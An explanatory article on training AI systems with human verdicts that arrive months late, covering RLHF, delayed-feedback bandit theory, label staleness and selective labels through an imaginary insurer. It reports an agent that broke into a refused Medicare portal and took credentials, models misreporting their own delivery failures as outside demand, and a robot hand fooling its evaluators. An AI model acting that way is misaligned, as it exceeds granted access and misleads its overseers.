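# Learning from human verdicts that arrive months after the action

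## What a delayed verdict is and what changes while it is pending

A delayed verdict is a human judgment of whether an action was right, given long after the action. Medicine, insurance and law have long relied on such judgments. A surgeon learns of a complication months after the operation, and an appeals court overturns a decision from the year before. AI systems now take similar actions when they decide claims, write code that other people come to depend on, and work unsupervised for hours. Developers train many of these systems on human judgments, which raises the question of what a system can learn from a judgment that arrives months later.

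The sequence from action to training update has five events. The system takes an action, the action has consequences, at once or slowly, and some of those consequences leave evidence that a person can find. People then weigh the evidence and give a verdict. Finally, a developer uses the verdict in a training update, which changes how the system acts. The delay, written *d*, is the time from the action to the verdict, and an action whose verdict has not yet arrived is a pending case.

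An imaginary insurer uses an AI agent to decide 100 claims a day. A panel of experienced claims adjusters rules on each decision 180 days after the agent made it, and the insurer replaces the agent's model every 60 days. When the first ruling arrives, 18,000 decisions are pending, 6,000 from each of the first three versions of the model. That ruling concerns version 1, but version 4 has just entered service. Every later ruling will also concern a model three versions older than the one in service. The first model that can learn from any ruling is version 5, which enters service on day 240, after the agent has made 24,000 decisions.

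This insurer's situation is easier than real ones in one respect, because its panel reviews every decision. Real reviewers mostly see refusals that someone complained about, so they may never see a wrongly paid claim.

### Policy, reward and regret

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that chooses actions. For the insurer, it is the version of the model that currently decides whether to pay each claim. A reward is a number that scores an action, and training adjusts the policy so that its actions score higher. Nobody can write a formula for how well a claim was decided, so developers get the reward from people, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

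*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they train the first model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In practice, they repeat the cycle. Developers use a reward model because human ratings are scarce, and once trained, it can score any number of outputs that no person has looked at.

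Theorists usually study delay in a simpler setting, the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandits of casinos. A player chooses again and again among several machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. The insurer is in much the same position, since once the agent has refused a claim nobody observes what would have followed from paying it. Regret is the total loss from not having chosen the best option from the start. Suppose the best available rule would decide 95 claims a day correctly and the agent manages 85. Regret then grows by 10 claims a day and stands at 1,800 when the first ruling arrives. (How much of such a loss the delay itself can add is the subject of regret bounds.)

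Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result, and by how much. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trace the difficulty to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They measure how well language models handle it with a simulated wholesale business, in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for 90 days. If the model delivers less than customers ordered, the restaurants and caterers quietly order less in the weeks that follow. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short eventually reduce a customer's order volume by two thirds.

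An audit covered 323 simulated quarters in which customers behaved this way, with nine leading models doing the buying. In 69 of those quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries explained the falling orders. In only 12 of those 69, it also protected all six customers from further shortfalls within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the decline to outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on the protection until day 71.

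A simulator has fixed rules and a known cause for every lost order, so causes would probably be harder to identify in a real business. The insurer's panel reduces this difficulty because each ruling is tied to a specific claim, but the ruling doesn't show which step went wrong. The agent may have misread a clause, never asked for the medical report, or trusted a forged invoice.

### Minutes and months

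Many delays in AI training are short. In *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, Raj (2026) lists the usual causes as programs that run a model's code to check it, large and slow models that grade answers, and queues of difficult cases for human reviewers, who reply some minutes later. By then the policy has gone through further training updates, so Raj measures the delay in updates rather than clock time. This makes sense here because only the policy has changed, and a code checker, for example, would still give the same answer ten minutes later.

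The insurer's delay can be counted as 180 days or as three model versions. If the insurer never replaced its model, the delay would still be 180 days, but the lag in versions would be zero.

Raj offers a mathematical correction for late scores. The proof assumes that the gap between the late score and a quick provisional score is independent of the length of the delay, which is easier to defend for short delays than for long ones. The assumption is close to true for a code checker, but hard to defend for a panel that meets six months after the event, since its members, their rules and their knowledge of how things turned out may all have changed by then.

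Waiting for verdicts also has different consequences at the two scales. In a toy problem with three states and two actions, where scores arrived 25 updates late on average, Raj found that pausing until every delayed score had arrived took 26 times as long as carrying on without them. An engineer could accept that large slowdown, but an insurer that paused for 180 days would have 18,000 customers waiting for an answer.

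### Where the months come from

Sometimes the harm itself develops slowly. A claim refused in January can leave an injury untreated, and the injury can become a disability by June. Audits add a delay because auditors review old records on a schedule. An appeal cannot begin until the affected person notices the error and files the papers, and litigation can add years. One action can go through several of these delays in turn.

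The dates of one 2026 case are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent had been assigned to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria.

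OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI undertook the review after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

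Eighty-three days passed between the break-in and the first notice to anyone in Australia. For up to 54 of those days nobody had noticed the break-in, and for at least 29 OpenAI knew about it but the Australian government did not. The break-in was over within about an hour, so nearly all of the delay came from the time it took somebody to look at the old runs and then pass the news on. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

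On 10 November, 144 days after the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a press conference that the incident was "completely unacceptable", though minor in its direct implications, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was still unclear that day whether the agent's conduct had broken any Australian law, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A single action can have political, technical and legal verdicts, each with its own delay, so a developer who wants to train on "the verdict" has to decide which of them to use.

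### Four changes during the wait

When the insurer's panel rules on day 180 that a decision was wrong, version 1 of the model may still have decided well. To see why, it helps to put dates on the ingredients of a rating. Casper and colleagues write a piece of human feedback as

$$y = f(H, x, \varepsilon)$$

where *x* is the output, *H* the human who rates it, *ε* random noise and *y* the rating. For a late verdict on an action taken on day *t*, the formula needs two more ingredients and a set of dates:

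$$y = f(H_{t+d},\ k_{t+d},\ x_t,\ w_t,\ \varepsilon)$$

Here *w* is the state of the world in which the policy acted, and *k* is what the evaluators know when they judge. The evaluators use the standards and knowledge they have on day *t+d* to judge an action taken in the world of day *t*. The developer then wants to apply the verdict to the policy of day *t+d*, which acts in the world of day *t+d*. With immediate feedback, *d* is zero and these dates are the same. Over half a year, the world, the evaluators' standards, their knowledge and the policy can all change, and each change makes the verdict less useful in a different way.

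The world can change while a verdict is pending. Suppose that in January the agent pays small burst-pipe claims without an inspection, which is sensible because fraud in such claims is rare. By May, a group of fraudsters has discovered the threshold for skipping inspection. In July, the panel reviews a January payment and correctly rules that it was right. Training on that ruling reinforces a practice that is now losing money. This problem is label staleness, where a verdict that is correct about a past action is no longer a good guide to current ones. A more careful panel would not help, because the panel made no mistake.

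The more general a verdict's lesson is, the longer it stays useful. Services Australia was already hardening its systems by mid-September, so a lesson about the specific vulnerability in that portal was useful only briefly. The lesson that an agent should not break into a system that has refused it access will stay useful for much longer.

**The evaluators' standards.** People who judge the same kind of case for months tend to change their standards, and sometimes an authority changes the standards for them. This is called evaluator drift. Suppose that in August the insurer's panel starts requiring a medical report for every back injury. Two identical claims, both paid without a report, can then get opposite rulings because one was reviewed in July and the other in September. A reward model trained on both rulings, without information about which standard applied to each, will learn a standard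 between the two that nobody on the panel ever held.

The Australian case includes such a change on a national scale. Information Age reports that five months after the breach, the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. An official review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by a model. A court would normally judge the events of June under the law in force at the time. Training has no such rule, and a developer may well prefer the newer standard, since the next model will have to meet it. The damage comes from mixing rulings made under the old and new standards without recording which standard each ruling used.

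A delay helps evaluators mainly when it brings new evidence. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat image. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, which looked the same on the image as reaching for it. A judge who could check later whether the hand was holding anything would not have been fooled. Extra time without new evidence helps much less. The same survey cites a study in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

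But the agent did not have that evidence when it acted. A panel that knows a claimant later turned out to be a fraud can easily find the January payment careless, even if nothing in the file was suspicious. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable once it is known, and outcome bias lowers the rating of a sound decision because it happened to end badly.

Information that arrives late can also be unsettled. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but on 29 September Stanciuc reported that the agent had stolen login credentials and internal files. An official judging the breach would have relied on different facts depending on which account they used.

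The policy changes while a verdict is pending. By the time the panel rules on version 1, version 4 is deciding the claims. Version 4 no longer makes some of the mistakes the panel finds, so it learns little from those rulings. It also makes decisions that version 1 never made, which is a bigger problem because no rulings exist for them. In RLHF, the reward model learns from outputs of the old policy and then scores outputs of the new one. The further apart the two policies are, the more the reward model has to extrapolate and the larger its error grows. This growing error is called reward-model drift, and changes in the world and in the evaluators also contribute to it. Versions 2, 3 and 4 were presumably trained on quick provisional scores in the meantime, and the panel may now overturn those scores.

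This is the only one of the four changes that the insurer controls. It could keep version 1 in service for the full 180 days, so that the first rulings would at least apply to the model still in use. But then every fault that its staff had found in the first week would also remain for half a year.

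## What waiting costs when nothing else changes

If the world, the evaluators and the model all stay the same, a ruling that arrives after 180 days is as useful as one that arrives at once. The insurer loses only through the decisions its agent makes in the meantime. Theorists of bandit problems have calculated how large this loss can get. It is modest when each option's results are random but stable, but can be very large when that stability isn't guaranteed.

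Suppose the agent can decide claims by rule A or rule B. Rule A is wrong on 10% of claims and rule B on 15%, but nobody knows this at the start. In bandit terms, there are *K* = 2 options, each decision is one round, and a year has *T* = 36,500 rounds. Bandit theorists also count the delay in rounds, so *d* = 18,000, the number of claims the agent decides while waiting for one ruling.

### Random but stable results

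For the first 180 days, the agent has no rulings to learn from. If it splits its 18,000 decisions evenly between rules A and B, 9,000 of them use rule B. Rule B makes 5 more errors per 100 decisions than rule A, so the split causes about 450 extra errors.

Picking one rule and sticking to it would be no better on average than splitting cases evenly. The insurer would make no extra errors if it happened to pick A and 900 if it picked B, so a coin toss also averages 450. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) use this symmetry in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* to prove a lower limit. Before the first verdict, the data look the same whichever rule is better. Any method the agent uses will therefore make at least 2.5 extra errors per 100 blind decisions under at least one assignment of the two error rates to the two rules. Even splitting never does worse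 than that, and it also produces rulings on both rules from day 180.

From then on the agent learns quickly. The panel delivers 50 rulings a day on each rule, and an ordinary significance test needs about 700 per rule to tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one fairly reliably. That would take two weeks and add 35 errors. Bandit algorithms usually need stronger evidence, because they compare the options again after every round and must not drop the better one by accident. With the margin that Lancewicki and colleagues used in some of their simulations, the agent would drop rule B after about 3,200 rulings on each rule, around day 244, and would have made 610 extra errors in total.

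Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that this pattern is general. In a stable world, delay adds a term to the regret and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \mathbb{E}[R_T^{0}] + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Here $R_T^{0}$ is the regret of the same learner with immediate feedback, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option *i* is than the best option, and $G_i$ is the largest number of verdicts on option *i* pending at any one time. For the insurer, the added term is at most 0.05 × 18,000 = 900 extra errors, whether the agent works for one year or ten.

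The proof relies on all rulings on the same rule being interchangeable. Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of rulings for each rule and run a learner designed for immediate feedback on the queues. When the learner picks rule A, it gets the oldest unused ruling on a rule A decision, whichever claim that ruling concerns. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps applying rule A to real claims until a ruling comes in. The learner therefore works exactly as it would without delay. The only waste is the surplus uses of a rule while its queue is empty, and these can never outnumber the pending cases.

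The choice of learner matters more when feedback is delayed. Many bandit algorithms, of which UCB (upper confidence bound) is the best known, always choose the option that looks best after a generous allowance for uncertainty. This works well with immediate feedback, because a run of bad results soon lowers an option's score. With a delay of 18,000 rounds, the agent can repeat a bad choice 18,000 times before the first bad result arrives, then do the same with the next untested option. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that UCB's extra loss from delay can grow with *K* times *d*, while the extra loss of a learner that splits its decisions evenly among the options it hasn't ruled out grows only with *d*.

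Suppose the insurer had ten rules and wanted 700 rulings on each. Splitting decisions evenly among the rules would take about 10 × 700 + 18,000 = 25,000 decisions, or 250 days. Testing the rules one after another could take 10 × (700 + 18,000) = 187,000 decisions, or more than five years. In simulations with 20 options, Lancewicki and colleagues found that UCB did better than even splitting when there was no delay, but fell behind it at a delay of around 200 rounds.

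Delay also adds a loss in problems closer to real AI training. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that take a sequence of actions before anyone scores them. The added loss is again proportional to the average wait, but it is multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of situations, actions and steps. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study options that share features, so a verdict on one option also gives information about others. If the wait doesn't depend on the verdict, the added loss is about the average delay of the slowest option, regardless of the number of features.

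### Results that may follow any pattern

The adversarial version of the problem drops the assumption of stability. The results of each option can follow any sequence, including one chosen in advance by an enemy of the learner. This can be a reasonable assumption for an insurer with organised fraudsters among its customers. Regret still compares the agent with the best single rule over the whole period, so the agent doesn't have to match somebody who switches rules at the right moments. But a ruling on a January claim may be useless as evidence about claims in July.

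The simplest remedy is to run many learners side by side. It goes back to a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, and Joulani and colleagues extended it to bandits and to delays of varying length. With a fixed delay it works like this:

1. Start *d* + 1 copies of a learner designed for immediate feedback.
2. Let copy 1 decide the first claim, copy 2 the second, and so on.
3. When copy 1's turn comes round again, the verdict on its first decision has just arrived, so copy 1 never notices a delay.

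Each copy decides *T*/(*d* + 1) claims. The best learners for immediate feedback have a regret of about $\sqrt{Kn}$ over *n* rounds, ignoring constants, so the copies together have

$$(d+1)\sqrt{K\,\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,K\,T}$$

Without delay the regret would be $\sqrt{KT}$. Delay has multiplied it by $\sqrt{d+1}$, where in the stable case it only added something.

The method is useless for the insurer. It would need 18,001 copies, each of which would decide only two or three claims all year and learn nothing from the others. The guarantee allows about 36,250 extra errors in 36,500 decisions. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) also points out that when delays vary, the longest delay sets the number of copies. A single ruling lost in the post would therefore ruin the guarantee.

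Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, get a better result from a single learner. They use a standard algorithm called Exp3, which assigns each option a probability and picks at random accordingly. When a loss arrives, Exp3 lowers the probability of the option that produced it. It first divides the loss by the probability that option had when it was chosen, so that results on rarely chosen options count for more. They simply make each update when the loss arrives, *d* rounds late.

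The risk is that by then the probabilities have moved so far that the update no longer fits them. A small learning rate prevents this. If it is at most 1/(*Ke*(*d* + 1)), where *e* ≈ 2.718, no option's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/*d* in one round. Over *d* rounds it therefore grows by less than a factor of *e*. The learner changes its mind slowly enough for old news to remain usable, and the regret is of the order

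$$\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of options and the delay now add up under the root instead of multiplying each other. With 100 rules to choose from, the copies would give the insurer a meaningless bound of 256,000 extra errors, and the single learner 25,700. With only two rules the gain is small, because the delay dominates. The bound is then about 25,600 extra errors a year, against 270 without delay.

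No algorithm can improve much on this. Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower limit for bandits in 2013, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later supplied one. In a simplified version of the argument, results change only at the start of each block of *d* + 1 rounds. By the time the agent hears how a rule did in one block, the next block has begun, and the old results don't help it predict the new ones. For the insurer, a year of 36,500 decisions has about two such blocks, so the agent has in effect two pieces of evidence, however many rulings the panel issues.

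If the error rates are 10% and 15%, the insurer can make at most 1,825 extra errors in a year, by using rule B for every claim. The figure of 25,600 is an upper bound that holds even if the error rates change arbitrarily from day to day. It amounts to 70% of all decisions, so it rules out very little. To lower the bound to 5 extra errors per 100 decisions, the agent would have to decide 7.2 million claims, which would take 197 years.

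Without delay, the regret is about log(*T*)/Δ = 210 in the stable world, where Δ = 0.05 is the gap between the rules, and about 270 in the adversarial world (both ignore constants). The insurer therefore gains little by assuming that its world is stable when rulings are prompt. When rulings come 180 days late, the regret rises to 660 in the stable world and 25,600 in the adversarial one. Nearly all of what the agent can learn from late verdicts depends on the assumption that old cases resemble new ones. Real worlds mostly change at a limited pace, which puts them between the two extremes, and the next section covers that case.

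An insurer may not know which kind of world it is in. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of the lower limits in both. It starts by splitting decisions evenly and drops options that do badly, as it would in a stable world. It still tries dropped options occasionally, in case one has become good, and it also checks whether its total losses are larger than a stable world would produce. If the checks fail, it switches permanently to an algorithm built for the adversarial case.

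In a stable world, delay then adds errors equal to the largest number of pending cases times the average gap, which for the insurer is again 18,000 × 0.025 = 450. (The full theorem also has a factor that grows with the logarithm of *K*.) An earlier algorithm of the same type could lose around $\sqrt{dT}$ even in a stable world, so hedging against an adversary used to add many errors there and now adds almost none. If the world turns out to be adversarial, the guarantee is still about 25,600 extra errors, and the checks that detect this also use rulings that are 180 days old.

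### Errors that have not surfaced yet

So far, the panel has ruled on every decision after exactly 180 days. Suppose instead that the insurer has no panel and learns of a wrong decision only through a complaint, an audit or a fraud investigation. Nobody reports correct decisions, so a decision the insurer has heard nothing about is either correct, or wrong and not yet discovered.

Online advertisers met this problem early. A person who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later, which advertisers call a conversion, and until then the click looks like a failure. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, deals with conversions that take up to a month. He adds a second model to the usual one, which predicts whether a conversion will come, to predict how long it will take. In data from the advertising company Criteo, only 35% of conversions came within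 an hour of the advertisement, and about 13% came more than two weeks after it. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, report these figures and build a bandit algorithm on the same idea.

Their correction is easy to derive. Let *θ* be the share of decisions that are wrong, and *F*(*a*) the probability that an error has surfaced by the time the decision is *a* days old. If the wait doesn't depend on anything else, a decision of age *a* looks wrong with probability

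$$\theta \, F(a)$$

Suppose that 10% of the insurer's decisions are wrong and that errors surface after an exponentially distributed wait averaging 180 days, so that $F(a) = 1 - e^{-a/180}$. After 90 days, a fraction $1 - e^{-0.5} = 0.393$ of the errors have surfaced. Only 3.9% of the decisions look wrong, and anyone who takes that as the error rate will think the agent is doing very well. Dividing 3.9% by 0.393 recovers the true 10%.

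Decisions of different ages each need their own share, so Vernade and colleagues divide the number of errors seen so far, *S*, by a corrected count:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{S}{\sum_s F(a_s)}$$

The sum runs over all decisions *s*, and $a_s$ is the current age of decision *s*. A decision made yesterday adds almost nothing to the count, while one made two years ago adds nearly 1. After the agent's first 90 days, its 9,000 decisions count as only about 1,918. Around 192 errors will have surfaced by then, which is 2.1% of 9,000 but 10% of 1,918.

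Without the correction, new rules look better than old ones. Suppose the insurer replaced rule A with rule B a month ago. Of the 30-day-old decisions under rule B, 2.3% look wrong, compared with 8.6% of the 360-day-old decisions under rule A. An engineer who counts silence as success would keep the worse rule. A developer who trains a model this way rewards it for errors that take a long time to surface.

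The same arithmetic gives the probability that a silent decision is wrong. At 90 days, 96.1% of all decisions are silent and 6.1% are wrong but haven't surfaced, so the probability is 0.061/0.961 = 6.3%. At 360 days it falls to 1.5%. A developer could use these probabilities in training instead of labeling every silent decision "correct".

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by a small number also magnifies chance variation. If the insurer had final verdicts on 1,000 decisions, the standard error of its estimated error rate would be 0.9 percentage points. With 90-day-old decisions and the correction, it is 1.6 points. For the same reason, Vernade and colleagues widen the margins of uncertainty in their algorithm while many verdicts are pending.

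They also compare the correction with ignoring recent cases until their waiting period is over. This works just as well in the long run, but the agent learns nothing until the first waiting period ends. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, an average delay of 500 and a cut-off of 1,000, the learners that ignored recent cases fell behind early and took a very long time to reach the same rate of learning. Commercial systems often can't wait. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes two common practices. One is to wait a long time for a positive label, and longer waits make the labels more accurate but the data staler. The other is to count every new case as negative at once and insert a positive copy if the conversion comes later.

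All this assumes that the insurer knows *F*. Vernade and colleagues think this is realistic because companies can estimate waiting times from past records, but those estimates can be badly wrong. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that waiting times in online advertising differ from one advertiser to the next, have long tails, often fit no standard curve and can change over time. If the insurer's errors take 360 days on average to surface instead of the assumed 180, only 22% of them will have surfaced at 90 days. Then 2.2% of decisions will look wrong, and the corrected error rate will be 5.6% instead of the true 10%. The insurer can't detect this mistake from young data, because at 30 days an error rate of 10% with an average wait of 180 days gives 1.5% visible errors, and an error rate of 20%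 with an average wait of 360 days gives 1.6%.

### When the wait depends on the verdict

The correction can mislead more seriously when some kinds of error surface faster than others. A claimant who is wrongly refused complains within weeks, while a fraudster who is wrongly paid keeps quiet. Suppose that rule A's errors are all wrongful refusals, which surface after 30 days on average, and that rule B's are all wrongful payments, which take 360. At 90 days, 9.5% of A's decisions and 3.3% of B's look wrong. Dividing both by 0.393 gives 24% for A and 8% for B, although the true rates are 10% and 15%. The insurer would therefore keep B, the worse rule. Separate waiting curves for the two kinds of error would solve the problem, but the insurer has the least data on the errors that take longest to surface.

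A panel that rules on every case also has this problem if it settles the easy cases first. Lancewicki and colleagues were the first to address the general problem, in which the delay may depend on the result in any way. Their learner doesn't model the delay. It computes two error rates for each option, one assuming every pending decision was right and one assuming every pending decision was wrong. If 60 of 1,000 decisions have been ruled wrong and 200 are pending, the error rate is between 6% and 26%, before allowing for chance. The learner drops an option only when its best case is worse than another option's worst case.

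This is safe but slow. When the wait is independent of the verdict, the harm from delay depends on how long about half of the verdicts take to arrive, because the missing half will resemble the half already in. When the wait depends on the verdict, the missing verdicts could all point the other way, so the learner needs nearly all of them. In the proof, the required share is 1 − Δ/4, which is 98.75% for the insurer's gap of 5 points. Lancewicki and colleagues also show that, in general, every method needs at least the time it takes for a share of 1 − 2Δ, or 90%, to arrive. If the waits for rulings are exponential and average 180 days, half of the rulings are in after 125 days, 90% after 414 days and 98.75% after 789 days. Allowing for the possibility that the wait depends on the verdict can therefore raise the relevant delay from four months to more than a year, and perhaps to more than two.

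Ordinary algorithms can fail when the delay depends on the verdict. Lancewicki and colleagues ran a simulation with three options and 60,000 rounds, in which good results on the best option and bad results on the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. UCB favoured the worse options at the start and never made up the loss. The usual learner that splits its trials evenly among the options discarded the best one, so its losses kept growing in proportion to time. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that when options share features, the loss caused by a verdict-dependent delay grows with the square root of the number of features.

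Some verdicts never arrive. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, finds that if the missing share is as large as the gap between the options' error rates, no algorithm can learn which option is better. Suppose that under each of two rules, A and B, the panel finds 85% of decisions right and 10% wrong, and never rules on the remaining 5%. If the unreviewed decisions are all right under A and all wrong under B, the true error rates are 10% for A and 15% for B. If it is the other way round, the rates are reversed. The two cases will always produce identical data, so whatever the agent does, in one of them it makes at least 912 extra errors every year.

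Han finds that learning remains possible below this threshold even if the best option never produces a report, because reports on the worse options eventually show that they are worse. The reports also don't need to identify the decision they concern, as long as they name the rule.

### Reports that do not name the action

Often the insurer won't know which rule produced a result. It may see only that complaints rose in March, or that fraud losses were higher this quarter than last. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study a learner that sees only the sum of the results that arrive in each round, not which actions produced them. Dividing by *F* doesn't help here, because the insurer can't tell which rule's count an error belongs to.

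One solution is to use each option in long unbroken stretches. If a stretch is much longer than the average delay, most results that arrive during it come from the option in use. After each round of comparisons, the learner also runs one surviving option for a while and discards the results that arrive during that time, so that results from earlier choices don't distort the next comparison. The loss from delay is then again an added term, roughly *K* times the average delay. The learner has to know the average delay or an upper bound on it.

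The theorem is encouraging, but the long stretches are hard on an insurer with a 180-day delay. If the agent uses rule A for two years and then rule B for two years, the comparison takes four years, and about 17% of the complaints that arrive during rule B's stretch are still about rule A. The method also requires control over the agent's choices. Pike-Burke and colleagues call assigning results to actions "hopeless" for someone who can only watch, unless there is further information about how the data arose. Putting a claim number on every complaint would be much easier.

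### Actions that never get a verdict

In many systems, the decision itself determines whether anyone will find out that it was wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the standard example. A judge decides whether to release each defendant before trial, and only released defendants can be observed returning to court or failing to. Judges did not jail defendants at random, so a model trained on these records learns from the cases that judges thought safe.

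The insurer has the same problem with payments. If nobody investigates paid claims, the share of wrongful payments discovered stays at zero however long the insurer waits, and the correction for pending cases would have to divide by zero. Training on the complaints alone would steadily push the agent towards paying every claim, because only refusals can be penalized.

Statisticians often correct unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented types of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why such methods often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision maker knew. If judges jail every defendant of a certain type, the sample has no released defendants of that type to weight. The paper proposes that where experts reliably make the same decision about a type of case, a developer can substitute that decision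 for the missing label. These substitutes are only as good as the experts' shared judgment, and they can't expose a mistake that all the experts make.

The insurer can fix this more directly by sending a panel a random sample of all decisions, payments as well as refusals. Verdicts that go missing at random do little harm. Lancewicki and colleagues show that if a share *p* of verdicts arrives, whatever their content, the learner needs about 1/*p* times as many decisions to reach the same conclusion. If the panel reviewed a random tenth of the agent's decisions, collecting 700 rulings on each rule would take 140 days instead of 14. The longer wait would lead to about 315 more errors, but the comparison would be fair. This works because a panel can judge a refused claim from its file. It is not enough for bail, because no panel can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to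 court. A court could find out only by releasing some defendants it would otherwise have jailed.

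## When the world or the evaluator's standard changes first

Even when a careful panel reviews a fair sample of decisions, the insurer learns from its rulings only how the agent should have decided six months ago. The labels may be stale because the cases, the facts, or the standard has changed since then.

A wet winter may bring flood claims, which the agent rarely saw in summer. In that case the old rulings are still correct, but most concern claims that have become rare. Fraudsters began to exploit uninspected burst-pipe claims, which changed the facts that make an action right. The standard changed in August, when the panel began to require a medical report for back injuries.

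*An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of change in a data stream, where cases keep arriving one after another. In virtual drift, the mix of cases, *P*(*x*), changes while the right answer to each case, *P*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. In real drift, *P*(*y*|*x*) changes. Real drift can come from a change in the world or in the evaluator's standard, and the definition does not separate the two. Developers need to separate them because a panel can re-judge old cases by a new standard immediately, but everyone must wait to learn how a new kind of fraud will turn out.

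Virtual drift is easy to mistake for a change in the agent. Suppose the agent catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If fraud rises from 2% to 10% of all claims, the agent's error rate rises from 5.3% to 6.5%, and the share of its flags that are correct rises from 25% to 64%, even though it treats each kind of claim as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore monitors the share of fraud caught and the share of honest claims passed, neither of which depends on how common fraud is. In the paper's experiments, an alarm based on these rates raised no excess false alarms when only the class frequencies changed, while alarms based on the overall error rate did.

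All these alarms need verdicts, however, so the insurer's alarm would sound at least 180 days after the change. Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

### How fast a verdict expires

A simple model gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose each kind of claim has one right answer, pay or refuse, which flips at random *r* times a day on average. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability that a correct verdict still holds *d* days after the action. A verdict that holds stops holding at rate *r*, and one that has stopped holding becomes right again at the same rate, so

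$$p'(d) = -r\,p(d) + r\,(1 - p(d)) = r\,(1 - 2p(d))$$

With *p*(0) = 1, the solution is

$$p(d) = \frac{1 + e^{-2rd}}{2}$$

If the right answer flips once a year on average, a verdict that is 180 days old still holds with probability 0.69. If it flips every 90 days on average, the probability is 0.51, so relying on the verdict is barely better than chance for the insurer.

The verdict's advantage over a coin toss halves every ln 2/(2*r*) days, which is 126 days at one flip a year and 31 days at one flip every 90 days. This gives a rough test of whether to wait for a late verdict. At one flip a year, a reviewer who answers at once and is right 75% of the time is a better guide than a perfect panel that takes longer than 126 days.

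More rulings don't help, because a flip affects all claims of the same kind together. Even if the panel issued 700 unanimous and correct rulings on burst-pipe claims, there would still be a 31% chance that all of them were misleading. The chance variation described in the previous section, by contrast, shrinks as rulings accumulate.

The model lets answers flip back, which makes old verdicts look more reliable than they would be if changes were permanent. With permanent changes, a verdict holds with probability $e^{-rd}$, which is 0.61 at a rate of one change a year and 0.14 at one every 90 days. At the faster rate, the insurer would do better to take the opposite of each ruling. The model also uses a single rate for every kind of claim. If nine kinds in ten never change and the tenth flips every 90 days, 95% of all 180-day-old verdicts still hold, but those on the tenth kind are worthless,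 so it is important to know which verdicts those are.

### Losses in data streams

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) and other work on data streams call the delay before a label arrives "verification latency". The latency is null if labels arrive at once, extreme if they never arrive, and intermediate if they arrive late, as with verdicts that take months.

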